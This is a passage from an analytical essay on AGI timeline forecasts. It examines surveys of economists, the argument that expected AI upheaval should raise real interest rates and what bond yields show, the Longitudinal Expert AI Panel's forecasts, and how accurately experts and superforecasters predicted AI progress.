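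Part of that larger jump may still reflect disagreement about timing. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so an AI expert who expects slow progress until then and AGI in 2038 would also forecast fast growth in the 2040s. Repeating the swap for 2025–29 mostly avoids this problem. Using the AI experts' probabilities then raises forecast growth by about 0.1 points, and using their growth forecasts raises it by about 0.4. The economists therefore seem to disagree with the AI experts mostly about how much AI would change the economy.

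The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow adoption, pointing to the decades it took for electricity and personal computers to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. These reasons draw on knowledge that most AI forecasters don't have, but because economists share this reasoning, they could also share a mistake about whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. The survey's website displayed historical growth prominently, which may have moved every group's forecasts closer to past rates.

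The survey also had ties to the network. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, who had both worked on how transformative AI might affect the economy, helped write it. But the results did not support the funder's view of AI and growth. No group's median came close to explosive growth, even when respondents were asked to assume rapid progress.

### Why expecting upheaval should raise interest rates

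*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) had already proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out what investors expect without asking them. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all public information. The paper won a prize from Open Philanthropy.

They argue that someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to cut spending now to save for later, so they save less or borrow. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct in ten years has no reason to save for that date either. If many investors expected one or the other, more people would want to borrow and fewer would want to lend, so real interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

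Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates to share prices because interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or fear it will cause extinction. Shares in AI companies might rise if investors expected AI to go well, but they can't reveal a fear of extinction.

The Ramsey formula expresses the argument as:

real interest rate = ρ + σ × g

Here g is the growth rate and ρ is time preference, which is how much less people value something because it comes later, including the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it. The term σ, the inverse of the elasticity of substitution, measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to spending that varies widely from year to year.

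With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 1 + 1 × 2 = 3%. Growth of 30% gives 1 + 1 × 30 = 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so an extra 5% chance of extinction each year would add about five points to the interest rate even if growth didn't change.

Nobody is certain of 30% growth, so Chow and colleagues also built a version with uncertainty. Each year, transformative AI might arrive. If it did, there was a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30%. Without any prospect of AI, the model gave a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. It then produced these increases:

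| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The increases are much smaller than the jump from 3% to 31% because investors care most about having money in the futures where they are poor. A bond's payout is worth little to them during an enormous boom, but it is still valuable if the boom never comes. Whether AI is safe has little effect on rates in this model, where changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

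At the end of 2022, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors didn't expect transformative AI within ten years and probably didn't think it very likely within 30 to 50. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could bet against government bonds. A rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would be worth about $1 trillion to those who had made that bet.

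This interpretation of the bond prices came partly from within the network, although the prices themselves came from outside it. Chow and colleagues state in the academic version of the essay that one of the three worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre close to effective altruism. In the forum version, they thank Trammell and Karthik Tadepalli, among others. These ties matter less than they would for a forecast, because outsiders can check both the theory and the yields.

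### What yields have done since

Long-term real yields have risen a good deal. The 10-year yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and 2.91% on 2 December 2026, the latter according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year yield reached 3.02% in August 2026, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026), and was still about 2.95% in late September.

If AI had caused the entire 1.4-point rise in the 30-year yield, the model would put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at a little over 20%. That is far below what the network's best-known forecasters now expect. But many things affect interest rates, so a better test is whether yields move when AI news comes out.

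*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Contrary to Chow and colleagues' prediction, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

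To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, yields moved by an amount that chance would produce only about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. Over a period twice as long, the movement was no longer statistically significant.

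They also used Metaculus to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI. Metaculus users moved their median date for AGI earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, while the changes around the other 13 were too small to distinguish from chance. This difference makes coincidence less likely, although many of the periods around releases overlap, especially in 2025, when there were 16 releases.

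In a standard model, the falls would mean that the average release lowered investors' forecasts of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in forecast growth would add up to 1.5 points, more than half of the growth the surveyed economists expect. It is hard to believe that impressive AI models made investors that pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi were also surprised by the size of the effects and considered other explanations.

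### Why low yields don't reveal a date

Under some of the other explanations, faster growth need not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI enriches people who own risky assets, but the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may earn less from their work. These people expect to be poorer, so they save more. Maresca had used a different model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) to argue that expecting transformative AI could raise interest rates well before it arrived.

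Chow and colleagues had already addressed the point about inequality. They argued that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so even a small group that expected to become very wealthy would push interest rates up by saving less. This argument holds if rich people want to spend their gains early. But wealthy households tend to save a larger share of their money, so an AI boom could increase the supply of savings and lower rates.

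Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They suggest that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so good news about AI makes its bonds safer and lowers their yields. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none of the simple explanations predicts that difference.

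Economists also dispute how closely growth and interest rates move together. Chow and colleagues plotted real yields in four countries against later growth and found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Several earlier studies, most of which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The four countries' data go back only a few decades and include no period of growth near 30%.

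Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gave people more of what they already buy, they would have less reason to save. But if it brought things nobody can buy yet, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people might save to afford them.

The economists' survey suggests a simpler problem, which is that low yields may mean either that investors expect AGI late or that they expect it soon but think it will add little to growth. The median economist expects growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, compared with 2.5% overall. If bond investors share that view, the Ramsey formula with the same values implies that even certainty about rapid progress would raise the real interest rate by only one percentage point. A 14% chance would raise it by about 0.14 points,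 too little to notice among everything else that moves yields.

Investors may also not have thought much about AGI. Chow and colleagues argued that investors rarely miss such large profits, and cited the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, after which shares in lithium producers rose 461% although the use of lithium was secret. But some people already knew what was in the bomb, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive. An investor who bets on it may lose money for years before others agree, and will never profit if AI kills everyone before then.

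*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond manager PIMCO, cites Andrews and Farboodi and suggests that AI may lower interest rates in the medium term even if it eventually raises growth. So an investor who takes AI seriously might well buy government bonds, the opposite of the bet that Chow and colleagues proposed.

Data centres also affect yields because companies that borrow to build them compete with everyone else who wants a loan. Five technology companies spent an estimated $448 billion on long-term investment in 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted that an AI boom would raise real rates for a considerable time because it would require so much investment. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February 2026 was in real yields rather than expected inflation. This fits Cowen's prediction, but it would also fit other causes,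 such as heavier government borrowing.

### Do investors add an independent estimate?

A bond yield combines the judgements of many investors with money at stake, few of whom have any connection to effective altruism. But these investors follow the same model releases as everyone else. Andrews and Farboodi found that around a release, the change in the 10-year real yield had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the change in Metaculus's date for AGI. (A value of 1 would mean that ranking the releases by either change gives the same order.) Investors and Metaculus users may interpret a new model independently, but both would be exposed to any misleading impression it gives.

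Bond prices also reflect some of the network's views. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, one of the people named most often in the deference survey, had publicly reported betting against 30-year government bonds. One person's bet hardly affects such a large market, but AI companies' spending may. If yields rise because those companies borrow to build data centres, the rise partly reflects their executives' optimism about AI, so treating it as separate confirmation of early timelines would count the insiders' views twice.

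Yields have not jumped by several points, and a numerical example shows how much that should change a reader's estimate. Suppose the reader starts with a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that investors already expect it if it is coming, and a 10% chance that they wrongly expect it if it isn't. Yields would have a 60% chance of jumping if investors expected transformative AI, and a 20% chance of jumping for other reasons if they didn't. Seeing no jump should then lower the reader's estimate only from 50% to 47%.

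A reader with more faith in investors and in the theory would learn much more from the same evidence. If investors would foresee the arrival 70% of the time, and yields would always jump when they did, the evidence would lower a 50% estimate to 25%. But yields fell around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, when under the theory they should have risen, which is a reason to prefer the more cautious numbers.

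## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026: superforecasters catch up with experts

Asking people when they expect AGI is simpler than inferring a date from bond yields, which requires a disputed theory. Since June 2025, FRI has asked the same group questions about AI roughly once a month. This group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), started with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI plans to run the panel for at least three years.

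In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AGI much later than the experts did. By the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected it slightly earlier than LEAP's experts did. How much this adds to the evidence depends partly on who was on the panel and what FRI asked them.

### Who is on the panel

FRI had relied heavily on volunteers in 2022. The *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* from Phil Tetlock's research team, apparently an early sign-up form for the 2022 tournament, was open to anyone who left an email address. For LEAP, FRI began with lists of the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), it looked for computer scientists with many citations or top-rated conference papers, leading economists, people who had worked on major AI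 models or at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at AI policy institutions. It added people *Time* magazine had named as the most influential in AI. Invitees could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations.

The 339 experts were 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

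FRI invited people from lists, so they couldn't nominate themselves, but they could decline. The lists had about 4,000 names, and 280 people (7%) completed at least one survey. People with ties to effective altruism were much more likely to take part, making up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. FRI defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received money from the movement. Staff of the top AI companies were less likely to take part, making up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited.

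Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers, which reduced the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and barely changed the results of the first three waves. The remaining 12% can't matter much either, because even if all of them gave earlier dates than the panel's median, leaving them out would only move the median from the 43rd percentile of the other experts to the 50th. But weighting can't correct for differences that FRI didn't measure, such as whether people who find AI exciting were more willing to respond.

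LEAP still has connections to the network. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, and its policy experts include staff from Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, as well as from Brookings and RAND. But LEAP's experts have considerably weaker ties to the network than those in the 2022 tournament. Of the 2022 experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, which is a much narrower test of ties than the one FRI used for LEAP.

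Self-selection was a much smaller problem among the superforecasters. FRI invited 67 through Good Judgment, the company that keeps the list of superforecasters, and had 60 on the panel. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 58 answered the second survey. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and earned about $83, while the median expert spent 44 minutes and earned about $167. Both groups could also win prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations.

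### A vote share reported as a probability

FRI described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 in the first wave (slow, moderate and rapid), much like those in the survey of economists. In the rapid scenario, AI could write Pulitzer-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

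But FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would choose each scenario, in 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A footnote described the answers as the chance that the panel would choose rapid progress, and FRI reported them as the chance of rapid progress itself. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the EA Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal, another forum writer, worked through its consequences and persuaded FRI to correct the paper.

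The difference can be large. Take a panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. This panelist expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people disagree about what they have seen. The best forecast of the vote share is then

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%,

more than twice the panelist's real probability. The average answer of 23% could therefore come from experts who thought rapid progress quite unlikely. It could equally come from experts who misread a question more than three pages long and gave their own probability. At least one panelist did so. David Mathers, a superforecaster who comments on the EA Forum, admitted to the mistake there. Since nobody knows how many others made it, the 23% has no clear meaning.

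FRI asked for a prediction of the panel's votes because it can count votes, but can't score a forecast of rapid progress if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that predicting the panel's verdict keeps a stubborn panelist's own view out of the forecast. The critic replied that a single number mixes the forecast of progress with the forecast of the votes. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think the panel will answer at random. The critic suggested asking for the probability of rapid progress first and then for a prediction of the votes. That seems right, and would have added only a few minutes to the survey.

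Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A panelist who expected less progress still had to predict votes for one of the three scenarios, and might have taken "slow" as the least that anyone could reasonably expect.

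Karger thought the criticism useful but said it didn't much affect the paper's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. One was that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed and that, where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress. That finding still holds after the correction because it rests on many other questions, but the paper's closest result to an AGI timeline no longer holds.

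### What the panel expected in spring 2026

At the end of 2025, the experts still expected slightly faster progress than the superforecasters. In the fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. The median expert also expected three companies with no more than five employees each to be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster expected this a year later.

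In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, METR's time horizon and AI's effect on society. For the effect on society, it used the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

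| Median forecast, unless stated | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Average level of AI's impact by 2040, forecast in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
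| The same, forecast in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as paying a person. This is a high bar because AI misses it by falling short in a single occupation.

#### Reading the AGI dates

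The median years of 2050 and 2047 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so they are earlier than the panel's unconditional medians. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and assigns half of that probability to the years up to 2050, gives it a 40% chance by 2050. The median expert also put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065, the experts' overall chance of AGI passes 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because the median 80% and the median dates may come from different experts.

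The panelists were also predicting a vote, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. The 2022 question similarly depended on Nick Bostrom's opinion. A majority of several hundred people is a better judge than one philosopher, but it may be slow to agree. A panelist who expects a system to meet the definition in 2042, and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2047. FRI has promised to run the panel for three years, so it is also unclear who would vote in 2050.

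The question did at least ask for the probability of a definite event, so it avoids the first wave's confusion between vote shares and probabilities. The vote also matters little for comparing the two groups, provided that they have similar opinions of the panel's judgement. Their medians are three years apart, a small gap compared with the 26 years between the experts' own dates of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters' forecasts are clearly no longer very different from the experts', but the gap is too small to conclude that superforecasters now expect AGI sooner.

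Both groups' dates are much later than those of the network's best-known forecasters. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of around 2031 for AGI when Epoch AI compared forecasters' predictions for 2025, 16 to 19 years before the panel's conditional dates. Six months after the panel's eighth wave, he and his colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. FRI's strict definition and the vote explain part of the difference. But someone who expects AI to outperform every AI researcher in 2027 is unlikely to expect it to take another 20 years to master accountancy, so most of the disagreement must be about AI itself.

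#### The next two waves

FRI's highlights from the next two waves, which ran until early July 2026, contain no new AGI dates. The panel's dates therefore predate METR's report on Anthropic and can't show whether that report changed the panel's views as it changed the network's.

On other questions the two groups stayed close. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought it as likely as not that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters had been much less worried about AI than the experts, but the two groups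 differed mainly over extinction, which is very different from an event that kills 50 people.

The superforecasters seem to have caught up with the experts more on when capable AI will arrive than on how much it will change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought rapid AI progress would cut deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 to 500,000, compared with 1.65 million if progress was slow. The superforecasters expected a smaller difference between the two scenarios.

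### Why the gap closed

In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, and the median expert gave 45.5%. LEAP's answers imply about 40% by 2050 for the experts and slightly more for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure roughly doubled, while the experts' fell a little. AI improved a great deal between 2022 and 2026 and everyone saw it, which must be part of the explanation, but that alone doesn't explain why the experts' figure fell.

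The superforecasters' move from 20.5% to 40% multiplied their odds by about 2.6. If the same evidence had persuaded both groups equally, the experts' odds would have grown by the same factor, taking them from 45.5% to 68%. FRI's stricter definition may have lowered the 2026 answers, but it should have done so for both groups.

#### A different set of experts

The change of experts in LEAP probably explains why the experts' figure didn't rise. Only 12 to 15 people answered the Bostrom question as experts in 2022, and they came from a group with strong ties to the network. A broader group would probably have given later dates even then. The conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed that summer gave 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, the same year the superforecasters gave for the easier milestone of advanced AI. Much of the gap between experts and superforecasters may therefore have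 been a gap between the network and everyone else.

This would also explain why LEAP's superforecasters were already close to its experts in the first wave. The experts' mix of professions mattered less, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences among the four kinds of expert, few of them statistically significant.

Recruitment can't explain why the gap narrowed within LEAP, though, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact in both the first and eighth waves. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20, which cut the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as AI's most likely level of impact. By the eighth, they most often chose "technology of the century", as the experts did.

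Forecasters did change their minds, but only modestly. Across the panel, 74% of people stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. The panel had at most about 60 superforecasters, so a few people changing their minds could account for much of that group's shift.

#### Seeing the experts' answers

If new evidence raised both groups' forecasts by the same 0.20 levels, it accounts for only about half of the superforecasters' rise. The superforecasters may have reacted more strongly to it because they started lower. Another possible reason is that FRI shows LEAP panelists the results of past waves so that they can compare their forecasts with other people's. A superforecaster could have learned in late 2025 that the experts' forecasts were higher, and moved towards them.

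Feedback of this kind drew the Zurich students' guesses together. It can't fully explain the change here, because it should have pulled the experts' forecasts down towards the superforecasters', and the experts' forecasts rose. FRI could measure the effect by withholding the results from a random half of the panel. Without such a test, the later waves are less independent than the first, when nobody had seen anyone else's answers.

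#### Borrowing from the network

The superforecasters may also have relied more on the network's work than they did in 2022, and they had the opportunity to do so. In a pilot survey described in August 2025 (METR 2025), METR and FRI asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI matched the best human researchers by 2027, including how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast. That scenario is close to the central one in *AI 2027*, so at least ten superforecasters had thought about it carefully, although they may not be the same people as LEAP's superforecasters.

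The panel's questions also give forecasters information from the network. FRI provides background and past data with each question, so all panelists start with much the same facts. In the eighth wave, these included METR's current measurement, an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters then gave almost identical forecasts for the end of 2026. If METR's measurements are misleading, they could have led both groups to make the same mistake.

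The two groups drew different conclusions from the measurement. Going from about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes one and a quarter doublings. At the historical pace METR measured, one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 is close to a simple extension of that trend, consistent with their tendency to start from past rates. The experts' answer of 2030 implies a severe slowdown, with each doubling taking two and a half to three years.

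The superforecasters apparently accepted METR's trend as a guide to the next two years, but their date for AGI remained 2047, so they used the network's data without adopting its conclusion. That is reassuring, because if they had simply deferred to people like Lifland, their date would have been near 2030. They could still have deferred in part, since a superforecaster who had expected AGI in 2060 could reach 2047 by giving 45% of the weight to a forecast of 2031.

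#### What the written explanations can add

Panelists explain each forecast in writing, so FRI can check whom they relied on. In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words. About 47% of the superforecasters' explanations exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

FRI's published highlights mostly sort these explanations by what people predicted and don't compare the sources each group cited. The evidence in them was public. For example, panelists who expected an early government restriction on an AI release cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and new powers under the EU's AI Act. This is consistent with both groups responding to the same public events. But highlights are chosen for interest, and someone who got a date from Metaculus or *AI 2027* might still defend it by citing the news.

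Highlights can also mislead. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that FRI's blog post about the fifth wave had lost the nuance of the full report, in which superforecasters discussed when AI would beat FRI's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its complaint is still a reason to count systematically how often each group's explanations mention METR, Metaculus, *AI 2027* and the Open Philanthropy reports. If superforecasters mentioned those names much more often in the eighth wave than in the first, and the increase was especially large among those who moved furthest, borrowing would be the best explanation for the extra half of their rise.

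## What the scored forecasts show

LEAP's written explanations may eventually show who borrowed from whom, but comparing forecasts with outcomes tests independence more directly. Enough short-term forecasts have now resolved to compare how accurately the groups predicted AI progress so far.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in FRI's 2022 tournament had known answers. Some were about AI, and the rest covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

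Analysts score a probability forecast by comparing it with what happened. The widely used Brier score, for example, counts an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 30% to an event that occurred gets (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, while someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

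Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

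Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
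| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the four results were separate pieces of evidence, a reader who began with even odds between the two groups' views of AI progress should end at about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, the ratios of the two groups' probabilities). But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds should be closer to what one question gives, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

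In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This probably helps explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was so similar.

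Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but there was no sign that even the median beat trend extrapolation.

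The gain from averaging shows that participants' errors were at least partly independent, because averaging identical errors would not have improved accuracy. The success of trend extrapolation is less encouraging, because forecasts that extend the same trend count as only one independent forecast. The extrapolation result covers all the subjects in the tournament, so it doesn't establish that extrapolation was the best way to forecast AI.

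FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The test is imprecise because somebody could score well by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons rather than AI. It also looked at forecasts of risk, so it doesn't show whether the people who best predicted AI benchmarks expected AGI sooner.

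### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and he himself had expected. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, belongs to the network, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He joined the LEAP panel that August, so he was scoring his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

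| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
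| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, at the current rate | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that a reader would have done well to take what those leaders predicted for the next six months and expect it to take six to 18 months.

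The panelists gave the answers in the time-horizon row in late April and early May, working from METR's figure of 1.5 hours. A model may already have reached three hours in April without METR having measured it yet, in which case the old figure could have made every group's forecast too low.

Todd blames some of his errors on uncertainty about which trend to extend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. This was reasonable, and many other people probably did the same. He also hadn't fully appreciated that benchmark scores can grow by a constant factor, so that a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

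*AI 2027* has a better record than most of these forecasts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The scenario was then 16 months old, so events were about two to five months behind it. This lag counts little against the forecast, because the authors' median dates were later than the scenario's.

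The scenario was more accurate about AI than about how people would respond. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges the chapter on early 2026, about automated coding, very close to what happened. The next chapter was less accurate, since the Chinese government apparently hadn't merged the country's AI projects and American companies hadn't become as secure as the scenario predicted. The largest error was in predicting a survey measure of how much the public was thinking about AI. The team left some older predictions out of the updated grading, so the 70 to 90% doesn't cover everything the scenario predicted.

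The grade may already be out of date. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the team had thought this was one of the areas where progress was furthest behind the scenario.

### Mathematics

The groups' largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. A year earlier, Grace and colleagues had reported a date of 2050, then 27 years away, for the same kind of problem.

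In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hong (2026) reported, in a Korean news article on mathematicians' response, that OpenAI had set thousands of AI agents to work on it and had a solution after 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis using the company's internal Claude models. Only 16 months earlier, the headline news had been that AI matched the world's best school students in mathematics.

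The wording of the researchers' question can't explain an error of almost three decades. Under the 2023 survey's definition, a task was feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so AI may have met the definition even before September 2026. The form of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, people asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by given years put it 34 years away, while people asked when it would reach given probabilities put it 17 years away. But halving the forecast of 30 years for a mathematical breakthrough would still leave 15 years, and the breakthrough took less than two.

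A median can make a group look more mistaken than it was. Someone who thinks an event will most likely happen around 2054 may also give it a small chance of happening within two years, and unlikely events sometimes happen. The 2054 figure may come from a fraction of the 1,580 researchers who took part in 2024, since only about 250 people estimated the date for each task in 2023. That is still enough people to show what the typical researcher expected.

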